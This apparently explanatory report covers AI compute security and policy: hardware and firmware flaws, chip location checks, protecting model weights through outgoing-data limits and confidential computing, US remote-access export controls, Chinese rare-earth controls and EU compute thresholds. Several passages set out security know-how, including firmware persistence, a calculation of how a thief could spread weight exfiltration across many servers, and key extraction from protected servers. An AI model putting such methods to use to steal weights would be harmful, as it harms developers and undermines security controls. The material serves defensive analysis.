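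| Board assembly | An added or replaced component | Bloomberg's 2018 Supermicro story, never substantiated | X-rays and photographs of sample boards |
| Shipping | A device or firmware added on the way | The US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment, according to leaked documents | Seals, and an identity check on arrival |
| Updates | Malicious firmware or drivers | Russian hackers hid code in updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020 | Signed updates, and separate checks of what is installed |

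The identity check on arrival relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip. The buyer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. This catches a replaced chip but not an extra device on the board.

Signed firmware works in a similar way. The chip holds a public key, and at startup it runs only firmware with a matching signature. Someone tampering with the chip in a warehouse can't produce that signature, but the manufacturer can, so neither check would have resolved China's question about Nvidia.

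The best-known claim of tampering at the assembly stage comes from Bloomberg Businessweek. In October 2018, it reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny spy chips on server boards made for Supermicro, and that these had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly shown an altered board. Such an attack is possible, but the story isn't good evidence that this one happened.

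### Flaws that researchers have demonstrated

Ordinary programming mistakes can give an attacker as much control as a backdoor, and researchers have documented many of them. Some of the most serious are in the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server board that lets staff restart, update and repair the machine remotely. The controller works even when the main processors are off, so software on those processors can't easily detect an intruder there.

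In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's controller software, which many server makers use. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could take over the server without a password. AMI released a fix, which each server maker then had to adapt for its own products. By June, the US cybersecurity agency had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

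In September 2025, the security company Binarly described flaws in Supermicro's controllers that let an attacker with administrator access install altered firmware. Such firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the server's software. One of the flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January, so Supermicro issued another.

GPU software has had similar problems. In 2024, the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives programs running in isolated containers access to the GPU. The flaw let a program escape its container and take over the whole server, which matters most where several customers share a machine. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and in 2025 Wiz found another serious flaw in the same software, which Nvidia also fixed.

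Chips can also have flaws. The security company Trail of Bits (2024) showed that one program on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs could read data that another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a language model's answers. Clearing the memory between programs prevents this. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers corrupted a neighboring program's data on an Nvidia A6000, which cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which can slow that chip by up to 10%.

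These cases justify installing updates quickly and keeping management networks closed. They provide little evidence about whether governments plant backdoors, because an accidental flaw can look the same as a deliberate one.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The American proposals that China's regulator cited are meant to catch smuggled chips. Foster originally wanted regulators to require both tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, concentrates on tracking.

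A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time for the round trip.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

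If a chip that is supposed to be in southern Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometers from the server. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a response from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response but can't make the signal travel faster. This location check fails if someone copies the chip's key to a device in the approved location, and a slow network can make a chip that is in the approved location seem farther away than it is.

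Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

The argument for the Act starts with weak enforcement of export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smuggled chips pass through many companies and countries, while the agency that polices export controls has very few resources. Automatic checks would show inspectors where to look. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

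Location checks would probably not stop all smuggling. A chip that stops responding could be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and a smuggled chip would keep working unless the law also required a way to disable it. Chips exported before the rules take effect may lack suitable software. The checks also can't detect a Chinese company using a legally exported chip over the internet. But they would make smuggling riskier for resellers, who would have to explain missing chips.

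Nvidia argued in 2025 that built-in controls create a single point of failure. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that let the US government read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence reduced users' trust. The argument is strong against remote shutdown, because an attacker who learns to forge the shutdown command could also disable the chip. It is weaker against location checks, since the chip only has to sign a number. But any added function can contain mistakes, and foreign buyers may not believe that a tracker only checks location.

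An early draft of the Act took some of this into account. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and required the commerce secretary to make sure the new mechanisms add no exploitable flaws.

The two sides also disagree about whether the tracking technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that Nvidia has called software location checks technically feasible, and that nobody can test them worldwide without deploying them. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*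 (2026).

Nvidia has since moved closer to the Act's supporters. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software covers over 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those in use. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Congress was about to question Huang over reported smuggling, so political pressure probably played a part. Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone.

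| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A House draft lists on-site audits, company certifications and location checks by signal as possible mechanisms |
| August 2025 | A proposed amendment requires location verification within a year of enactment |
| March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a version |
| July 2026 | Senators prepare to add the Act to the annual defense bill |
| December 2026 | The negotiated defense bill includes the Act |

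The March vote came a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among the mechanisms, so the department may never require signal-based checks. Another weakness, Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler could move chips around before the inspectors arrive.

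As of December 9, both chambers still had to vote on the Act (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). It will probably become law, because Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). With a one-year deadline, the requirement would apply by about the end of 2027.

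### Model weights on machines that change use

An attacker who controls a server can also steal the model on it. The example model's 100 gigabytes of weights would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for the research behind it, and can train away its safety restrictions.

Serving machines are harder to protect than research machines because they hold the model weights while accepting requests from outside users all day, often in many locations. A developer can close off a research cluster almost completely, since only its own staff and software need access. A machine that serves users by day and joins a training job at night moves between the exposed environment and the closed one.

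An intruder on a serving machine may find only the weights of a released model. If the machine is later switched to training and altered firmware survives the change, the intruder may then reach unreleased models and the training code. When a machine moves from research to serving, research data left in memory could end up on a machine that outsiders can reach.

In 2019, Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its management controller and gave the server back. When the researchers got the same server again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the controller's firmware between customers.

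A careful developer can do the same when a machine switches between serving and research by wiping the memory, reinstalling the firmware, restarting the machine, checking the result and issuing new passwords and keys. If this takes ten minutes, a machine that switches twice a day loses 20 minutes. With the 99 handovers per chip a day in Ant Group's simulation, cleaning would take 16.5 hours a day, which is too long for fast lending to be practical. Fast lending therefore makes more sense between jobs with the same level of protection, such as two models that both serve users.

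RAND, an American research organization, made the most detailed public recommendations in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, the highest meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, prepare for disloyal employees and hire outsiders to attempt break-ins. For the strongest protection, it also recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how much data can leave.

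These recommendations are difficult for a company with many users to follow. Keeping few copies of the weights conflicts with serving them from thousands of machines, and isolating research prevents the company from saving compute by easily moving machines between research and serving.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve certain kinds of access to weights. It said at the time that its security standard was not designed to stop states that specifically target the company. OpenAI reportedly blocks all outgoing internet connections unless someone has approved them.

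In the example from the first section, two H100s serving 240 users produce at most about 19,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 77 kilobytes a second. If the network capped outgoing traffic at that rate, a thief who took over the entire connection would need 15 days to send the weights. Hiding them in 1% of the traffic would take about four years.

The limit is much less effective across a fleet. A thief who controlled 1,000 such pairs could send a different part of the weights from each and finish in a day and a half using 1% of the traffic. Storing each weight less precisely would shorten the time further. A developer also has to watch for unusual patterns across all its machines.

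A research cluster has no users to answer, so its limit on outgoing data can be far lower. At one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 100 days. But reinforcement learning with scattered machines needs a high limit, because the trainer keeps sending new weights to every site that generates rollouts. Each of those sites then has to be inside the protected area and defended too.

None of this stops outsiders from training a cheaper model on the answers, which they receive through normal use.

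### Confidential computing and rented data centers

When a developer rents chips, the data center's owner controls the building, the management controllers and often some of the software. Confidential computing tries to protect the weights even from the owner:

1. The server's processor and GPU start in a protected mode that blocks other software, including the owner's, from reading their memory.
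2. The hardware produces a signed report of the firmware and software it is running. This is called attestation.
3. The developer's own system compares the report with the versions it expects.
4. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, which the protected program then loads.

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with the H100. Zhu and colleagues found in a 2024 benchmark that it slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Most of the delay came from moving data between the server's CPU and the GPU, because the system has to encrypt that data in transit.

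That delay matters more when machines switch uses often. Nvidia measured about 4 gigabytes a second for encrypted transfers on early H100 systems. At that speed, the 373-gigabyte model that Ant Group reloaded in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds would take 93 seconds to load, or about 12 if eight chips could each load their part at full speed at once. Nvidia says its Blackwell chips remove most of this delay.

Confidential computing also has known gaps. The H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, relying instead on the difficulty of tapping connections inside the package. Mistakes in the developer's program can still leak the weights. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed with TEE.fail that a person with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers. The keys could let an unprotected machine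 pass as a protected one, and the method also undermined Nvidia's attestation. Intel and AMD don't expect their products to withstand such attacks, so the main remedy is to control physical access to the servers.

The hardest thing for a tenant to control is the access that the owner's technicians have to the hardware. Confidential computing makes it much harder for a cloud company's software or a remote intruder to copy the weights, but it offers less protection against those technicians, so tenants also have to rely on contracts, cameras and inspections. Large cloud companies have strong commercial reasons not to steal from customers, and they usually have more experienced security teams than a new neocloud.

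Attestation also depends on the chipmaker. A developer that rents Google's TPUs in Google's data centers relies on a competitor for the hardware, the keys and the building, and can't check all of them independently. A developer with several suppliers, such as Anthropic, could keep its newest models at the sites it trusts most, but the more models it restricts this way, the less freely it can move work when one supplier runs short.

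## Export controls on chips, remote computing and rare earths

A few governments can also decide who gets compute, because their countries control steps in the supply chain that everyone else depends on. The United States uses its control over chip technology to limit what Chinese AI developers can buy and, since November 2026, what they can rent. China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which go into chipmaking machines and data center equipment, and has restricted exports of both.

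### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its rules didn't cover computing power supplied over a network. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

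The new rule took effect on November 19. It controls the chips in the data center, not the rental service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, and it applies wherever the data center is.

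"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as another law firm explains in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100:

- TPP of one chip = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- chips needed to reach the limit = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

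With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the limit is about 200 to 330 chips depending on the version, or three to five racks of 72.

This is a low limit for an AI developer. Renting 758 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million. MiniMax reportedly spent $141 million on research compute in a year, which would rent about 8,000 H100s at the same price, more than ten times the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100.

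Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to linked data centers, which share resources and balance work as a single system. Cloud companies therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer over several sites. The limit also covers later changes of use. A data center that bought its chips to serve European customers needs a license before it can switch more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, even though the switch might take only minutes.

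BIS will consider each license application separately, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. How much compute Chinese developers lose therefore depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Other provisions tighten the checks that chip manufacturers and packagers must make on designers from countries subject to license requirements.

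Parts of the rule could face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals "significant but contestable". BIS has to enforce the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS (2026) stated when announcing it.

### Four years of changing controls

The first broad controls, in October 2022, stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links between chips, but BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to it a year later. Since November 2023, Chinese-owned companies outside China have also needed a license to buy these chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which expanded licensing for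 chips and model weights, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

The rules for Nvidia's chip sales to China changed even faster. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company can ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American users. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. Nvidia's August 2026 forecast suggests that few sales followed.

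### How the rule affects training and serving

The rule applies to both training and inference. BIS's summary emphasizes training, but its explanation covers computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. The main use-based exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop. This exception requires checking that a Chinese customer uses the exempt chips for recommendations and not to train a language model, which the same hardware could also do.

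The limit restricts training more than serving. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need about seven and a half months for the example training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even at 10% utilization, the same chips could serve the finished model at about 750,000 tokens a second, enough for 65 million people who each use 1,000 tokens a day, if demand were constant.

Measuring chips by TPP has a similar effect, because it leaves out memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 limits. It has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is about as fast, so it is poor at training and quite good at decode. About 5,100 H20s would have the same total TPP as 758 H100s, 12 million, but would read memory more than six times as fast. If the H20 is still outside the controlled categories, rented H20s don't count toward the limit.

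A Chinese developer could use such chips to generate rollouts and save its faster ones for pretraining and for updating the weights.

### What Chinese labs could lose

Large data centers in Malaysia have become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026). Parekh argues that the US government chose to allow this. One reason to allow it was that the chips stayed outside China, so the United States could still cut off access. Another was that Chinese developers kept paying for American technology and writing software for it.

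According to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, about twice as long as now, if it loses all its overseas computing. This is the most specific prediction about the rule's effect, but nobody outside the company can check it. A complete loss is also the worst case, since BIS may grant some licenses and smaller rentals remain legal.

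Losing much less than half of its compute could cause Moonshot such a delay. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 40 for serving and 60 for research, and rents 30 of the 100 abroad. If it loses those 30 and keeps serving all its users, its research compute falls from 60 units to 30. The time between releases would then double if it depended only on research compute.

The developer could also protect research by turning users away. In July 2026, before the rule existed, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its compute (Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). At Alibaba, serving users seems to have left less compute for research instead. Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put a huge amount of compute into next-generation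 research, while his own team needed most of its resources just to meet demand.

Over time, training will probably suffer more than serving, because serving brings in revenue and can run on older or Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but, after repeated failures, had gone back to Nvidia's for training while still using Huawei's for inference. Chinese developers that publish their weights, unlike most of their American rivals, can also let companies elsewhere serve their models on those companies' own chips, although the developers then lose much of the revenue.

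### Smuggling and the bill in Congress

Some Chinese developers also use smuggled chips, but nobody knows how many. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The best evidence comes from criminal cases, such as the charges against a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026, but these cover only the smuggling that investigators found. The evidence is weaker for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan.

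The November rule could make smuggling more attractive, because a developer that can no longer rent chips legally may pay more for smuggled ones. The new license requirement for the five countries should make smuggling harder, so the overall effect is unclear and will depend on enforcement.

Congress was considering further limits in December 2026. Besides the Chip Security Act, the negotiated defense bill included two other measures on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll. Faisal said Congress was moving to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. A law would be much harder to reverse than a BIS rule, and the administration has already changed its terms for the H20 and H200 several times. In January 2026, the House passed a separate bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. If it became law, it would weaken the legal objections to the November rule.

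### Where rare earths, gallium and germanium matter

China's controls work mostly through machines and equipment, because a finished AI processor contains very little of these materials.

| Material | Main uses in computing | Chinese export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Efficient power converters for servers; lasers that send data through optical fiber | Licenses since August 2023; ban on sales to the US from December 2024, now suspended |
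| Germanium | The core of optical fiber; some transistors, mixed with silicon | Same as gallium |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets for precision motors, including those in chipmaking machines | Licenses since April 2025 |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | Licenses since April 2025 |
| Erbium | Amplifiers for long fiber connections | Added in October 2025, now suspended |

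The last three rows list rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and it produces nearly all newly refined gallium.

A shortage would affect AI compute slowly, because chip plants could keep using their existing machines as long as spare parts and coatings lasted. The first problems would probably be late deliveries of new machines, power equipment and optical links. Manufacturers can also stockpile these materials more easily than finished chips, because they need only small amounts, which don't become obsolete.

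### What China demanded in October 2025

On October 9, 2025, China extended its rare earth controls to goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The listed goods included magnets and the metal targets that chip plants use to deposit thin films. The controls also covered goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology. A Japanese magnet maker could therefore need a Chinese license to sell to a customer in the Netherlands.

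Under the October rules, China would also review rare earth exports case by case if they were for processors of 14 nanometers or finer, flash memory with 256 or more layers, the machines that make or test such chips, or AI research with possible military uses. China would generally deny licenses to military users. Its approach closely resembled that of the United States, which has long claimed similar powers over foreign chips made with American technology.

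If China had enforced the rules strictly, it could have slowed deliveries to ASML, TSMC and the memory makers at the same time. It could also have used the license applications to learn who supplied whom, which would have been valuable even if it had approved every application.

### The suspension and its new deadlines

China suspended the October rules after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In return, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year (Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025)). That rule extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The rare earth controls of April 2025 stayed in force.

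| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 9, 2026 | China extends the suspension of the October rules, but only to January 10, 2027 |
| November 16 | The United States announces the rule on rented chips |
| November 17 | China's Commerce Ministry warns of countermeasures |
| November 24 | China extends the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to January 27, 2027 |

The first extension of the pause on rare earth export curbs came as China and the United States prolonged their trade truce before another meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The two countries were still negotiating a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)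 reports that the ministry warned of countermeasures over a U.S. rule on data-center chips.

China still extended the other suspension a week after that warning (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. But both suspensions originally lasted a year, and the extensions last only two months. If talks fail, China can let them expire in January, before the 90 days for existing data centers run out in February. The short extensions look like a way for China to keep up the pressure.

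The ban on selling any of these materials to American military users never stopped.

### How strong China's position is

Within about two months of the April 2025 controls, several carmakers had stopped production lines because they lacked magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for about a week. Chipmakers reported no comparable stoppages, perhaps because they use less, hold larger stocks and can pay far more per kilogram, as they did when helium ran short.

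The gallium ban seems to have done less damage. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, a tiny share of the economy. That figure could understate the harm to a few specialized industries that have no substitute for these metals.

Buyers also found ways around China's ban on direct antimony sales to the United States. Reuters reported in 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban, although neither country mines much of it. China has the same enforcement problem with metals that the United States has with chips, but metals are harder to trace because a refinery can melt and mix them.

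### Whether the controls hold China back

The strongest evidence that American controls slow China is how few AI chips China can make. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H100s. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to more than four times that many H100s.

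Huawei may not have had enough memory to reach even that target. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910C chips at eight stacks each. At 16 gigabytes per stack, they would hold 32 million gigabytes, about 1% of what the world's HBM makers could supply in a year at the rate of late 2025. Huawei had relied on imported stacks bought before December 2024, when the United States restricted HBM sales to China. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that those controls were meant to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its domestic chip industry.

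Both figures for Huawei and CXMT are forecasts made before 2026. Huawei has since planned chips with memory of its own design, so actual output could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to change the comparison much.

Chinese developers have also described the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's late-2025 report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to using less training compute than the leading American developers. These statements are fairly good evidence, because a company usually gains little by admitting that its product is behind.

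The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it wants to sell in China, but Chinese policy is also evidence for it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. It also reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government's target for producing working chips with it was 2028.

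Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and the controls had less effect on developers who copied those methods. But American developers can use the same methods on far more chips.

It is hard to know how much of this progress the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal the next year, long before the first broad AI chip controls. China would have supported Huawei even without the controls. But the controls probably made private companies more willing to buy Huawei's products, which subsidies alone had not achieved.

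The two arguments partly concern different controls. A ban on selling or renting Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Huawei can make to meet that demand. As long as memory limits production, more demand will mostly raise prices and lengthen waits. It will raise output only once CXMT and other suppliers expand production. The November rule will therefore probably slow Chinese developers over the next year or two and strengthen Huawei later.

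Whether that is a good trade for the United States depends on how valuable a temporary lead is. People who expect AI to help build better AI think a lead of a year or two could grow, which would make delaying Chinese developers worthwhile even if it strengthens Huawei. If Chinese developers can catch up cheaply by copying published methods, the delay is worth less, and the United States may have given up Nvidia's influence in China for little benefit.

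China's controls carry the same risk. After China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japanese companies invested in an Australian mine, recycled more and redesigned products. Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. The Pentagon bought a stake in the American rare earth producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Japan's experience suggests that new mines and refineries will take most of a decade to substantially reduce American dependence, so China's threat should stay effective for at least as long as the American one.

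## The EU's training-compute threshold and the growth of inference

Some laws impose extra safety duties on developers of any model whose training used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. Both thresholds apply to training compute, but developers increasingly improve results by using more compute on each answer.

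### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The EU's AI Act has two lines for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must then document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", as the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider then also has to:

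- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that the model will cross it
- test the model, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

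| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the fuller duties | $500 million |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

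For a company with $68 billion of annual revenue, about Anthropic's recent rate, the EU's maximum is around $2 billion.

The US federal government has twice set a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and neither is still in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same figure to define which model weights needed an export license.

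Neither threshold is high for a leading developer. Under the two sets of assumptions used earlier for the example run, 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million or $22 million in chip time. If a single run could use all of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, it could do that much arithmetic in about two hours at 40% utilization.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. An amendment to the Act that summer postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but did not change that date. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

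The Commission's AI Office began enforcement on August 24 by sending its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office prefers to start with technical talks and use its other powers if those fail (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

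The office may lack the staff to do much more than this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

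### What counts as training compute

The Act describes only briefly what counts as training compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They don't bind providers or courts, but they show how the Commission will apply the law. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

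| Counts | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and any other computation that directly updates the weights | Evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training the existing weights that a developer merges or builds on | Training a larger model whose answers teach this one |
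| | Training a separate reward model, which scores answers |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something |

Training compute continues to count toward the threshold after a model is released. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run, and treats everything the provider later does to it as part of the same model. A model could therefore be released below the threshold and cross it a year later through more post-training.

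Providers can estimate total training compute from their hardware (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization) or from the model's design, for example with the 6ND formula. An operation counts the same at any precision, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reaches the threshold in about half the chip time. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

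### A model that crosses the line after pretraining

Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. If reinforcement learning then adds 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total rises to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

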